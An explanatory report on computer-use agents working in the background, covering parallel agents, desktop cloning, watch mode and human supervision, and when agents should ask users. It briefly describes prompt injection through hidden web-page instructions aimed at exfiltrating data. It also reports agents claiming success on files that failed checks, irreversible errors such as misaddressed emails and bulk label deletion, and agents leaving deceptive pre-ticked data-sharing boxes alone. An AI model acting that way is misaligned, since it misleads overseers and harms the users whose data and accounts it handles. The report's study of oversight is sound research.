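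The other 33 silent failures came from dividing the work. In 20, the planner split the task badly. For one shopping task, it told each worker to bookmark the cheapest offer in its own shop, and no agent compared the offers across shops. In the remaining 13, the workers' results were correct, but the planner combined them into a wrong answer.

The planner is unlikely to catch such mistakes because it reads only the workers' reports. In one example, four workers edited spreadsheets. One accidentally moved some cells instead of selecting them, then noticed and recovered. All four reported success and the planner answered "Done", but the saved files failed the check. ParaGUI can send workers out again when a report mentions a problem, but it does not inspect the finished files.

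*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) describes a similar pattern in web research that an agent can split into parallel questions. After training, agents often finished more confidently without fully solving the task.

### Steps are not seconds

ParaGUIBench measures steps and tokens, not elapsed time. The critical-path count leaves out the planner's own model calls, including those that divide the work and combine the results. In the workbook example, if each step takes 7.5 seconds, as on the visitor form, the 20 steps on the critical path take 150 seconds and all 62 steps in sequence would take 465, a speed-up of 3.1. But the planner also has to work before the first round, between the rounds and at the end. If it needs 15 seconds each time, the parallel run takes 195 seconds and the speed-up falls to 2.4. Step times also vary between models, so the 38.7 steps of ParaGUI and the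 75.9 of Claude do not show that ParaGUI was twice as fast in elapsed time.

A round can also last longer than its step counts suggest. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) reports that in a tutoring system running three agents at once under moderate load, each agent typically took 2.9 to 3.0 seconds, but the parallel phase took 4.0 seconds, or 37 percent longer. This was because the system had to wait for all three agents, and one was usually slower than normal.

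*SwarmBench* (2026) measures parallelism gain, which is the total time of all model and tool calls divided by the wall-clock time. This captures delays that step counts miss. But like the parallelism degree, it is calculated only from the parallel run, so a team that does a lot of unnecessary work simultaneously still gets a high score. Only timing the same task with one agent and with several shows whether the team was faster.

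### Timing agents on the same tasks

*Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (Winston, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of running agents on 27 browser tasks, using imitations of a food delivery service, an email service and an online shop. In the serial version, one agent did the whole task. In the parallel version, several agents shared it. With hedging, several agents each attempted the whole task, and the system took the first result.

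| Strategy | GPT-4.1: seconds | GPT-4.1: success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: seconds | Gemini 2.5 Pro: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 157.3 | 58.0% | 129.6 | 70.4% |
| Parallel | 166.2 | 67.9% | 148.5 | 88.9% |
| Hedging | 130.3 | 70.4% | 98.4 | 71.6% |

With both models, always splitting the task was slower than using one agent. Splitting helped with requests such as collecting the first three reviews from each vendor, but not with finding the prices of a croissant and an iced latte, which were on the same page. Hedging, where several agents attempt the same task, was fastest because some agents got stuck on awkward buttons and menus, but usually at least one did not.

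Splitting a task among parallel agents may still appeal to a user who has left the work running in the background. With Gemini, it took 19 seconds longer but raised the success rate by more than 18 percentage points, and redoing a failed task would usually take the user more than 19 seconds. But these averages don't show how often splitting helps in ordinary use, because the tasks were chosen so that each strategy was best for a third of them. Both models were also well behind the leading ones by 2026.

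The same researchers saved far more time by avoiding the screenshot loop. Their planner writes a short program from ready-made tools, such as one that adds an item to a cart, so the model doesn't have to decide on every click. Over 37 web tasks, this approach averaged 11.7 seconds per task, compared with 122.1 for an ordinary browser agent. Preparing the tools takes 25 to 90 minutes per application, so the approach suits applications that an agent uses repeatedly.

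### Why a team can be slower than one agent

Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, explain the slowdown by two costs that a single agent doesn't have. Each worker has to find out things that the planner already knows, which they call re-exploration. Afterwards, someone has to reconcile results that don't fit together, which they call alignment. Splitting is worthwhile only if

*slowest worker's time + re-exploration + alignment < sum of all the workers' times*

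Suppose an agent takes 65 seconds to register each visitor. It would register two visitors in 130 seconds, and two agents working at once could do it in 65. But if they also spend 40 seconds learning how the office writes its department names and 40 correcting entries that don't match, the job takes 145 seconds. With twelve visitors and three agents, the same 80 seconds would matter much less, because the job would take 340 seconds instead of 780.

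To make this decision, an agent has to estimate how long each part will take, and language models are bad at that. Lin and colleagues found that they tend to answer with the time a person would need, and can even misjudge which tasks will take longer. Models are better at predicting how much text they will write, so SquidAgent uses that estimate instead. It also starts each worker with a copy of the planner's conversation, and writes down shared conventions before the workers begin. Across nine tasks, it was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. None of the tasks involved operating a screen. The amount of text would probably be a poorer guide for screen work, because a screen-operating agent waits after every action, and Lin and colleagues point out that the amount of text doesn't capture waiting for tools.

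Running several agents at once doesn't always save time with current models either. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu et al., 2026) timed coding agents on ten long tasks, using GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. Both can start helpers, called subagents, on request. In Codex, subagents made the work 1.34 times as fast with no change in accuracy, but raised the cost per task from $9.01 to $25.80. In Claude Code, they slowed the work and raised the cost from $20.31 to $30.88. Subagents repeated parts of each other's investigations, and the main agent added more rounds of testing. On one task, Claude Code's main agent spent 73 percent of its time waiting for its subagents.

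Mao and colleagues' own system has no main agent. Its agents take jobs from a common list and post what they have learned, including failed approaches, where the others can read it. Two Opus 5.5 agents working this way averaged 65 minutes per task, compared with 131 for one, and cost slightly less. Four agents were 2.49 times as fast as one, but their accuracy was three to four points lower than that of two agents. The researchers tested their own design on ten tasks chosen because they were long. Even so, the results show that how agents share information can matter as much as how many there are.

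When a task is mostly serial, extra agents can use many more tokens while saving little time. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment, teams with assigned work used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent on mostly serial tasks and were 1.13 times as fast.

### Copying a running desktop

Hedging and similar methods need several attempts to start from the same point. This is easy if the task begins on a public web page, but harder if the agent is halfway through a job, with unsaved changes in a spreadsheet and a browser signed in to the office system. To try three ways of continuing, the system needs three copies of the desktop in exactly that state.

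*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, May 2026) presents a system that copies a running desktop. The desktop runs inside a container, a closed-off part of the computer with its own programs and files. TClone briefly freezes the container, records which programs are running and what they have open, and rebuilds them in a new container. Both desktops use the same data in memory until one of them changes something, and then only the changed part is duplicated. Files work in a similar way. Each copy has its own screen, pointer and clipboard, so an agent can click in one copy without disturbing the others or the user. TClone saves a permanent version to disk in the background while the copies are already working.

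When one attempt succeeds, TClone can replace the user's desktop with the one from that attempt and discard the others. It can also return a desktop to an earlier state after a mistake.

Huang and colleagues compared TClone with KVM, which copies a complete virtual machine, and with CRIU, a Linux tool that saves running programs and restores them. On an ordinary desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, keeping 16 copies took TClone about 10 seconds and CRIU more than 50. The copies used about 9 gigabytes with TClone and 14 with CRIU. Agents using GPT-5.5 finished whole tasks up to 1.9 times as fast with TClone as with KVM, and up to 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU. The gains were largest on short tasks, where copying had taken up most of the time.

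These results compare ways of copying a desktop. Huang and colleagues did not time an agent that makes a single attempt without copying, so the results don't show that trying several routes finishes a task sooner. Each extra attempt also needs its own model calls, and the tokens spent on discarded attempts are wasted. Other research suggests that exploring several routes can make agents succeed more often, which Huang and colleagues give as a main reason for building TClone.

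TClone cannot undo anything that has left the computer, such as an email or a payment. When it makes a copy, it cuts connections to outside servers, and each copy has to connect again. The system can restrict a copy's network access, hold back its outgoing actions or require the user's approval. Without such a barrier, racing is risky outside a test. Winston and colleagues found hedging useful on tasks such as "Buy any taco", and on their imitation website it didn't matter if several agents placed an order. On a real site, the user could pay for every order. In a race to register a visitor, every copy can fill in the form, but only one should press Submit.

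## What happens to live supervision when the user stops watching?

To stop an agent from registering a visitor for the wrong month, a user has to see the agent pick the date, realise that it is wrong and step in before the agent presses Submit. An agent working in the background usually has no user at the screen to do this. But people who watch also miss steps, misunderstand them or react too late, so users lose less protection by leaving than it may seem.

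### Why a step is hard to judge

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of research on how reliable these agents are, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a small icon or checkbox can have large consequences. On the visitor form, the only sign that something is wrong may be the name of the month above the calendar.

Agents also increasingly use commands and short programs in place of clicks. Chen and colleagues note that these are often easier to log, but each one does more, so a mistake matters more. A user watching an agent delete files one at a time could stop it after the second file, but a single command can delete the whole folder. When an agent does click, the screen may have changed since its last screenshot, so the click can land on something neither the agent nor the user expected.

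When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it warned that web pages can contain malicious instructions in invisible parts of the page. Even a user who is watching the screen can't see these instructions and can only notice that the agent has started doing something odd.

Before launching Operator, OpenAI tested its model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling ordinary use, such as purchases and email management. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), the product's safety report, the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, so noticing them late would have done little harm. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. The model sent an email to the wrong recipient, removed email labels in bulk twice, ordered the wrong food and put the wrong date on a medication reminder.

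Watching helps most with errors like these five, but several of them look like normal progress. For example, if the agent creates the reminder the user asked for but sets the wrong date, the user will notice only by reading the date and remembering the right one.

### Live view, pause and takeover

Operator showed its browser on one side of the screen and a written account of its work on the other. Users could take over from either Operator or ChatGPT agent, and could give ChatGPT agent new instructions partway through a task without losing its earlier progress. In Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent that OpenAI released in October 2025, users who choose to watch can stop the task or take over, according to Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025).

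These controls only work if somebody uses them. If the user leaves, the agent keeps working until it finishes or needs something, and a notification that the task is done comes too late for the user to stop anything.

Background work makes watching harder even for a user who is still at the computer, because the agent's window takes up screen space and attention. On a locked Mac, Codex covers every display, so a user at the machine can't watch it work. They can still interrupt Codex by pressing a key, but they can't see what they are interrupting. Sitting at a locked Mac therefore doesn't satisfy OpenAI's advice to stay present for sensitive tasks.

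Takeover can also fail when the user comes back. When MacStories tested ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, the agent sometimes asked the reviewer to take over while the interface was frozen.

### Watch mode: the agent stops if the user leaves

Unlike these controls, OpenAI's watch mode requires the user to be present while the agent works. In Operator, it applied to certain websites where a mistake could do more harm. OpenAI gave the example of email, where the agent might accidentally share sensitive information. If the user became inactive or moved to another page, Operator paused, and the user could resume the task on returning.

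Whether Operator kept working after its user walked away therefore depended on the website. On a grocery site, it kept filling the cart until it needed a login or a confirmation, but on an email site it stopped. OpenAI kept this arrangement when it gave Operator a newer model, and its safety report for that version again names email as a site the user must watch.

| Control | What a user who is present can do | What happens if the user is away |
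|---|---|---|
| Live view | See the agent's screen and, in some products, its written plan | The agent carries on unseen |
| Pause or stop | Halt the task at any point | The agent carries on |
| Takeover | Operate the agent's browser directly | The agent waits if it has asked for help, and otherwise carries on |
| Watch mode | Follow the agent on sensitive sites | The agent pauses until the user returns |

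ChatGPT agent had a stricter version. Once the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the run, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). If the agent signs in to an email account five minutes into an hour-long job, the user has to stay for the other 55 minutes, even if the agent spends most of them reading public web pages. OpenAI announced this rule at the same launch where its product lead said that users were not meant to sit and watch.

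OpenAI had reasons for caution. In one set of tests, a malicious page tried to make ChatGPT agent fetch sensitive data for an attacker, and the agent resisted 67 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for Operator with its newer model. These figures are for the models alone, without the automated monitors, confirmations and watch mode that OpenAI added. A user who sees the agent leave a restaurant search to open an email about a password reset has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong.

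Watch mode could check whether the user was present, but it could hardly check whether they were paying attention. In its description, OpenAI does not explain how the software detected inactivity. Presumably a user could keep the page open, move the mouse now and then, and read something else.

Outside sensitive sites, ChatGPT agent could in some cases go ahead if the user did not answer its request for feedback, according to the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents on an MIT website.

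Atlas kept a form of watch mode. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains that the agent pauses on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user is watching. When Atlas came out, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison complained that its main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch carefully at all times. The next day Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, published a fuller account, which according to Fortune (2025) covered systems for detecting and blocking attacks, watch mode, and a "logged out mode" in which the agent works without the user's accounts. Logged-out mode protects the accounts whether or not anyone is watching, but the agent can't do any job that needs one.

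Atlas was also short-lived. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*, OpenAI decided to withdraw the browser when it launched ChatGPT Work in July 2026.

OpenAI appears to have moved away from requiring users to watch. When it launched ChatGPT agent, it said it might revisit watch mode and would keep adjusting how much oversight it required. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work keeps running after the user leaves, and OpenAI's current help page suggests using it for jobs on signed-in sites, such as reconciling invoices and updating records in accounting software. The agent pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, and the user can ask for a link to take over the browser.

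OpenAI does not mention watch mode in that help page. It may still apply on some sites, but nothing on the page indicates that the agent will stop when the user leaves. A user who signs in to the accounting software and goes to lunch relies on the agent to pause before doing anything important.

### Slowness gave watchers time

A slow agent has one advantage for the person watching it. The user has more time to notice a mistake before it takes effect:

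*time to intervene = rounds between the visible mistake and its effect × seconds per round*

On the visitor form, the agent picks the day in its fifth round and presses Submit in its eighth. If each round takes 7.5 seconds, as assumed earlier, a user who sees the wrong month has 22.5 seconds to stop the agent. That is probably enough time to check the date against an email and click Pause.

Grouping actions cuts the form from eight rounds to four, which also gives the user less time. The agent now picks the day in its third round and presses Submit in its fourth, which leaves the user 7.5 seconds. If the agent also needed only one second to decide and one more to get its next screenshot, the user would have two seconds, less than most people need to read the form.

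The leading agents of 2026 still pause for long periods, but they do more between pauses. GPT-6 Astra's times on short desktop tasks work out to roughly 15 seconds per round, with about three actions in each. If the agent picks the wrong day in one round and submits the form in the next, a watcher may have about 15 seconds to step in, but almost no time if it does both in the same round. How the agent groups its actions can therefore matter more to a watcher than its average speed.

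Slowness was never a reliable safeguard, because the extra time helps only a user who is still watching, and long waits led people to turn to their phones in Pu and colleagues' interviews. A company that wanted to give users time to step in could delay only the few actions that matter and let the agent otherwise work at full speed. An approval prompt does this by holding the action until the user answers.

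### Five agents and one watcher

Running agents in parallel takes up much more of a watcher's time than any speedup of a single agent. For example, if five agents each take a step every 5 seconds, they produce 60 steps a minute in total. A person who needs 3 seconds to see and judge each step can follow only 20 of them, so two thirds go unwatched.

| Agents, each taking a step every 5 seconds | Steps per minute | Share one person can follow |
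|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | All, using 36 seconds of every minute |
| 2 | 24 | 83% |
| 3 | 36 | 56% |
| 5 | 60 | 33% |

At this pace, one person can follow every step of only one agent, and doing so takes more than half of their time. One person could follow all five agents only if each slowed to one step every 15 seconds. This assumes the user loses no time switching windows, which is optimistic because each window shows a different task at a different stage.

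The user could do better by looking at each agent's screen in turn instead of trying to follow individual steps. At 3 seconds a screen, the user returns to each agent every 15 seconds, soon enough to see a wrong date that stays on the form for 22.5 seconds before the agent clicks Submit. If the date is there for only 7.5 seconds, the user will miss it about 70 percent of the time. The user also has to keep checking continuously, which leaves no time for other work.

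The fan-out of five worked out earlier is consistent with this because it assumes that nobody looks at an agent until it stops. A user who wants to catch mistakes as they happen cannot ignore an agent for minutes at a time.

### How well do people watch?

The best direct evidence on watching a screen agent comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Dark patterns are deceptive interface designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share personal data. The researchers built 16 mock websites modelled on popular shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern.

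They first tested six agents without supervision. Operator did best, avoiding the trap on 11 of the 16 sites and stopping to ask the user on the other five. However, the agents rarely recognised that a design was deceptive, and they often avoided a trap only because they took the first or cheapest option. When they did notice one, they often left it alone if dealing with it took extra steps. For example, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both saw that a data-sharing box was already ticked and left it that way.

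The researchers then recruited 22 people who did not know what the study was about. Each did eight of the tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight. When overseeing, they watched a recording of Operator with its written plan beside its browser. They could pause the recording, let it run to approve Operator's actions, or skip the task to reject them.

Overseeing an agent helped people avoid deceptive designs on most of the sites where there was room to improve. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results show one in only ten. The avoidance rate stayed at 100 percent in four tasks and fell in two. The simple average over all 16 rose from 72 percent to about 85. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice moves a rate by about nine points.

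The weakest results for overseers came on the same five sites where Operator, on its own, had stopped to ask.

| Deceptive design | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
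| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

On the other eleven sites, at least 90 percent of overseers avoided the trap, but Operator had already shown that it could avoid the trap on those sites without help. Outcomes on the five sites in the table depended more on the person's judgement, and on three of them at least half of the overseers accepted the deceptive design. Overseers also left some tasks unfinished, often stopping when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping through the terms and conditions. Stopping kept them safe even when they had not identified the trap.

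People saw less when they watched the agent than when they did the task themselves. They reported noticing nothing manipulative after 66 percent of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59 percent of those they did alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, but later returned to the website and thought they might be too small.

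The display added to the effort of supervising the agent. Eight of the 22 participants described switching between the written plan and the browser, and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had done something, because the display showed its actions but not its reasons. This guessing took time away from checking the website.

The researchers used recordings partly to avoid long waits, so participants may have had less time between actions than with a live, slow Operator. In other ways the conditions were easier than real use, because each person watched one agent at a time, with no other work to do, in a session of about an hour. Someone who glances at a background window while writing an email will probably notice less.

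### Vigilance and over-trust

People are poor at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1948, grew out of concern that wartime radar operators were missing signals. His participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and had to report when it occasionally made a double jump. The task lasted two hours, and participants missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

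In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that engineers who automate an industrial process often leave the operator to monitor it and take over if it fails. But people can't monitor well for long when little happens, and operators who no longer do the work by hand lose the skill they need to take over. Similarly, an employee who hasn't filled in the visitor form for months may no longer remember which department names the system accepts.

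Automation that usually works creates a further problem, which researchers call complacency. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. People became substantially worse at noticing the system's failures after about 20 minutes when its reliability stayed constant, but they noticed more failures when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they did it very well whether or not the system's reliability varied.

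This last result is a serious concern for background agents, because their users are doing something else. It also suggests that better agents could make users watch less carefully. A user who sees an agent register 50 visitors correctly has little reason to check the date on the next registration. However, these experiments used simple displays, and a screen agent's work may hold people's attention better than a pointer on a dial.

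### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions of experience, the figure was over 40 percent. These figures are only indirect evidence about agents that click through applications, because they come from a coding agent.

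Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users (a turn is the work that follows one message from the user). They seem to have moved from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This change probably explains part of the increase, since someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has less need to interrupt.

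The figures cannot show whether experienced users caught more or fewer mistakes, because nobody counted the ones they missed. People who use a tool 750 times are also likely to be those it serves well. This style of supervision is also safer in coding, where a developer can usually undo a bad edit to a file. An office worker who interrupts a screen agent just after it presses Send is too late to stop the message.

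### Is watching worth the user's time?

Watching an agent takes away most of the benefit of delegating to it, and in the earlier example of a 12-minute task, watching took the user longer than doing the task by hand. When Operator came out, Futurism compared its user to somebody supervising a grandparent on Facebook and asked how useful an agent could be if people couldn't trust it to work reliably. Willison thought that using Atlas's agent was like watching a beginner learn to use a computer. If people also watch badly, as the evidence suggests, a user who stays at the screen spends all that time and is still only partly protected.

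This is a good argument against watching every task, but a weaker one against ever watching. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the share of people who accepted a harmful default setting fell from two thirds when they worked alone to a fifth when they oversaw Operator. Spending a few minutes at the screen for that protection is reasonable when the task involves a bank account, but not when the agent is comparing hotel prices. Watch mode made a similar but cruder distinction. In ChatGPT agent, once the agent had entered a sensitive site, the user had to stay present for the rest of the run, even when the agent was only reading.

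The people in the experiment wanted to divide the work differently, letting the agent fill in personal details or find a setting but choosing between products and making any decision about money themselves. Tang and colleagues suggest that agents mark on the web page itself what they have checked and what looks manipulative, so that users don't have to follow two panels. They also want the agent to raise doubtful points while leaving the user free to step in at any time.

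A background agent can still ask for help while the user is away by sending a question to their phone, but the user can no longer watch for mistakes and step in. One early Operator user, whom Futurism quotes, complained that it "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to". That user was watching and could intervene. Someone who has left the agent to work will hear only about the problems the agent recognises.

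## When should an agent working unattended stop and ask?

An agent can't count on an absent user to spot its mistakes, so most products have it contact the user at certain points. It may show a plan before it starts, ask for access to an application, ask for approval before it pays for something, or hand over the browser when a website requires a password. Each of these steps gives the user a chance to prevent an error but also takes some of their attention. If they don't respond, the agent may have to wait.

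### When agents make contact

Plan approval happens before the work starts. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* explains that the agent may ask for missing details and then presents an action plan. The user can request changes, and then confirms or declines each task, or taps "Confirm all". This causes little delay because the user is still at the screen. But a plan covers only what the agent knows at the start. A plan to register twelve visitors won't mention that the form asks for the name of each visitor's host, because the agent hasn't opened the form yet.

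Permission to use an application limits where an agent can act but doesn't approve any particular action. Claude asks before it uses each application, and the user can also blocklist applications so that the software automatically refuses Claude's requests for them. Blocklisting suits an absent user because nobody has to respond. Apple plans its own controls for macOS 27.3, according to Infobae's *Gemini de Google ya puede manejar una Mac* (2026). They will let users limit an application to particular folders and other applications, and show when one application is controlling another. All these permissions are coarse. For example, access to an email program covers both reading and sending messages.

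Confirmation applies to a single action. According to Google's *The new era of browsing*, Chrome's auto browse feature, which lets Gemini carry out tasks in the browser, pauses before a purchase or a social media post. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* describes an approval dialog in Cowork, a Copilot feature that shares its name with an Anthropic product. The dialog previews the action and has a button that names it, such as Send or Post. Microsoft tells users to check the recipients and content, and says they are responsible for what Copilot does on their behalf.

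Sign-ins used to require the user to take over the browser. Now, with the user's permission, Google's password manager can sign in to a site in Chrome without sharing the password with Gemini. When the agent still needs the user, a notification appears at the top of the browser, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. That works for someone writing an email in the next tab, but someone in a meeting needs a message on their phone.

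### What Copilot Tasks, Claude and Gemini pause for

Microsoft announced Copilot Tasks in February 2026 as a research preview. It works in the background with its own computer and browser. The three companies make different promises about when their agents will stop.

| Action | Copilot Tasks | Claude on Mac | Gemini on Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an application | Not mentioned at launch | Asks for each application, and again for the full screen | User chooses the applications |
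| Spending money | Asks for consent | Trained to avoid transferring funds | Stops at payments |
| Sending a message | Asks for consent | No specific promise | Asks before "key actions" |
| Deleting files | Not mentioned at launch | Trained to avoid it | Designed to ask before permanent deletion |
| Signing in | Not mentioned at launch | No specific promise | Stops |

The entries for Gemini combine Google's announcement with details that Infobae takes from Google's help page and the news site 9to5Google. Google itself promises only that users can approve key actions before they happen, and it doesn't define those actions. Microsoft refers to "meaningful actions" and gives spending money and sending a message as examples.

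Anthropic relies more on training Claude to avoid certain actions than on a list of required confirmations. It warns that Claude may occasionally act outside those limits, and says users should block sensitive applications rather than depend on the training. It also strongly advises against using the feature with applications that contain other people's personal information. On a strict reading, that rules out the visitor form, which holds twelve people's names.

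Microsoft's promise is hard to reconcile with some of its examples. *Copilot Tasks* suggests having the agent monitor hotel rates and "auto-rebook when the price drops". If the agent asks for consent overnight, the rate may be gone before the user answers. If the user consents once at the start to every later booking, they approve purchases they haven't seen. Microsoft does not explain which it intends.

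### How one question brings the slowness back

Suppose a user gives an agent a 20-minute task and goes straight into an hour-long meeting. At minute 4 the agent finds two suppliers with the same name and asks which one to use. It sits idle for 56 minutes until the meeting ends and the user sees the question. It then needs another 16 minutes to finish, so the result arrives at minute 76.

The 56 minutes are blocked time, during which an unattended agent waits for an absent user. Answering the question may take the user only a minute, but the wait makes the task take almost four times as long. An agent that worked twice as fast would ask at minute 2 and finish at minute 68, saving only 8 of the 76 minutes.

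| What the agent does | Result ready at minute |
|---|---|
| Has no question | 20 |
| Settles the question before the user leaves | 20 |
| Asks by phone and gets an answer at minute 10 | 26 |
| Finishes everything else and holds back only the last minute of work | 61 |
| Asks at minute 4, but first does 12 minutes of work that don't depend on the answer | 64 |
| Asks at minute 4 and waits | 76 |

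When the agent asks a question therefore matters more than how long the question takes to answer. A question before the start causes almost no delay, and one at the end leaves the user waiting one minute after the meeting instead of 16.

The agent also has to check the site again before acting on a late answer. After 56 minutes, the site may have logged the agent out, or a $40 fare may now cost $55. If the price has gone up, the user's approval of $40 doesn't cover the new fare.

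### Asking less often and at better times

Whether a question is worth asking depends on what happens if the agent guesses:

*ask if chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of answering + cost of waiting*

In the earlier example, an interruption took 2 minutes of the user's time and redoing the task took 12. If the wait does no harm, the agent should ask when its chance of guessing wrong is above 2/12, or about 17 percent. An urgent deadline raises that threshold. If a wrong guess could send money to the wrong supplier, the harm is far greater than 12 lost minutes, and a one percent chance of error may be enough reason to ask.

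The agent has to estimate its own chance of being wrong, which is difficult. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) said that his coding agent was wrong about 10 percent of the time when it explained its own actions, but still sounded confident.

Grouping questions reduces both interruptions and blocked time. Suppose the 20-minute task raises a second question after 12 minutes of work. If the user answers the first at minute 60, the second arrives at minute 68, when they have probably started something else. An agent that looked ahead could ask both together. Better still, it could spend its first two minutes opening every form and site the task needs, then ask its questions before the user leaves. Some would turn out to be unnecessary, because the agent wouldn't yet know which problems it will meet.

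While an agent waits for an answer, it can continue on other branches, the parts of the task that don't depend on that answer. If it doesn't know one visitor's department, it can enter the other eleven visitors and leave that one until last. As with splitting work among several agents, this helps only where the parts are independent.

The agent can also limit itself to reversible steps while the user is away. It could fill in the visitor form and save it as a draft, compare flights without booking, or write emails without sending them. When the user returns, they approve the consequential steps all at once. Asking at the end causes the least waiting, but some sites can't save drafts, and a half-finished booking may expire.

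Deciding which actions are reversible takes care. Gemini on the Mac makes temporary backups of the files it changes, but deletes them when the user starts a new task or after 24 hours. TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac* cites these backups to reassure readers, but someone who gives Gemini three tasks in a row may lose the first backup before checking the first result. A backup also can't recall a file that Gemini has already shared. Google advises developers not to use its computer-use model at all where "serious errors cannot be corrected".

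Scheduled tasks are the hardest case because nobody may be reachable when they start. Google warns that users may not be able to stop an unintended task if a scheduled Gemini action runs while they are offline, and it advises against scheduling anything sensitive.

Some products let the agent continue without an answer. Microsoft's Cowork has a Skip button that tells the agent to proceed without further input, and ChatGPT agent could in some cases proceed when the user didn't reply. This removes the wait but relies on the agent's guess, which is sensible for a report's layout but not for the recipient of a payment.

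### What developers settle before the agent starts

People who use agents heavily already put much of their effort into preparing before a task starts. Dhanorkar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 and published the study in June 2026. Twelve of the 17 also worked at Microsoft. The interviewees described two kinds of preparation, which the researchers call a priori control and co-planning.

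A priori control means setting limits before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly updated a file of instructions that explained the project to the agent, and called it "the most important asset". Others left the default settings alone. Even those who set limits often felt they had little control over what the agent did, and some worked in a sandbox, where mistakes could do no damage.

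In co-planning, the developer and the agent work out an approach together. Developers questioned the agent's proposals, told it which of several methods to use, and sometimes wrote the key piece of code themselves to show what they wanted. They also divided large jobs into small ones, so the agent had fewer decisions to make without them. One had learned "do not completely go hands-off" after an agent made a technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and decided differently elsewhere.

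The developers rarely watched their agents work. The researchers suspect this is because small tasks finish quickly and are easy to check afterwards. When something went wrong partway through, correcting the agent often failed. One participant found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. If that is common, answering an agent's question four minutes into a task may help less than giving it the same information at the start.

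Preparation has drawbacks too. Developers couldn't always tell how much detail an agent needed, or when explaining a task would take longer than doing it. Small tasks also bring the user back more often, which makes it harder to hand over an hour's work and leave. These developers were experienced programmers who could judge a technical plan, but someone asking an agent to compare insurance policies may not know which decisions to settle in advance.

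### Magentic-UI

Microsoft Research built several of these ideas into Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype it released in May 2025. A lead agent directs others that operate a web browser, write and run code, and work with files. The browser and the code run in containers (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025).

The lead agent first writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can add, delete or rewrite steps, or ask for a new version, and work starts only after the user accepts the plan. If a step is impossible, for example because a website is unreachable, the lead agent can write a new plan, but it needs the user's permission to follow it. Users can save a plan that worked and reuse it, so they don't have to explain the same job twice.

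Magentic-UI lets the user interrupt the agent or take over the browser while the agent works. It also has action guards, which are checks before particular actions. A developer who adds a tool marks each of the tool's actions as always, never, or possibly needing approval. For the last group, a language model judges whether the action could be irreversible, and if so the system asks the user. Users can choose how often they want these requests, and they can list the websites that the agent may visit without asking.

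The user can run several sessions at once. A list beside the conversation marks each one as working, finished or in need of an answer, so the user can find a stopped session without opening them all. This shortens the time sessions spend waiting for an answer when the user is at the computer, but helps little when the user is in a meeting.

Mozannar and colleagues tested how much occasional help improves the agent's results on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Magentic-UI answered 30.3 percent correctly on its own. The researchers then paired it with a second language model that simulated the user. Accuracy rose to 42.6 percent when the simulated user ran on a more capable model, and to 51.9 percent when it had extra information about the task.

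The agent asked for help in 10 percent of tasks, about 1.1 times per task on average. In 18 percent of tasks, it relied on the simulated user for the final answer. Asking for help in 10 percent of tasks cannot by itself explain a gain of 12 or 22 percentage points, so part of the gain must have come from tasks where the simulated user supplied the answer. A real user who did that would be doing some of the agent's work.

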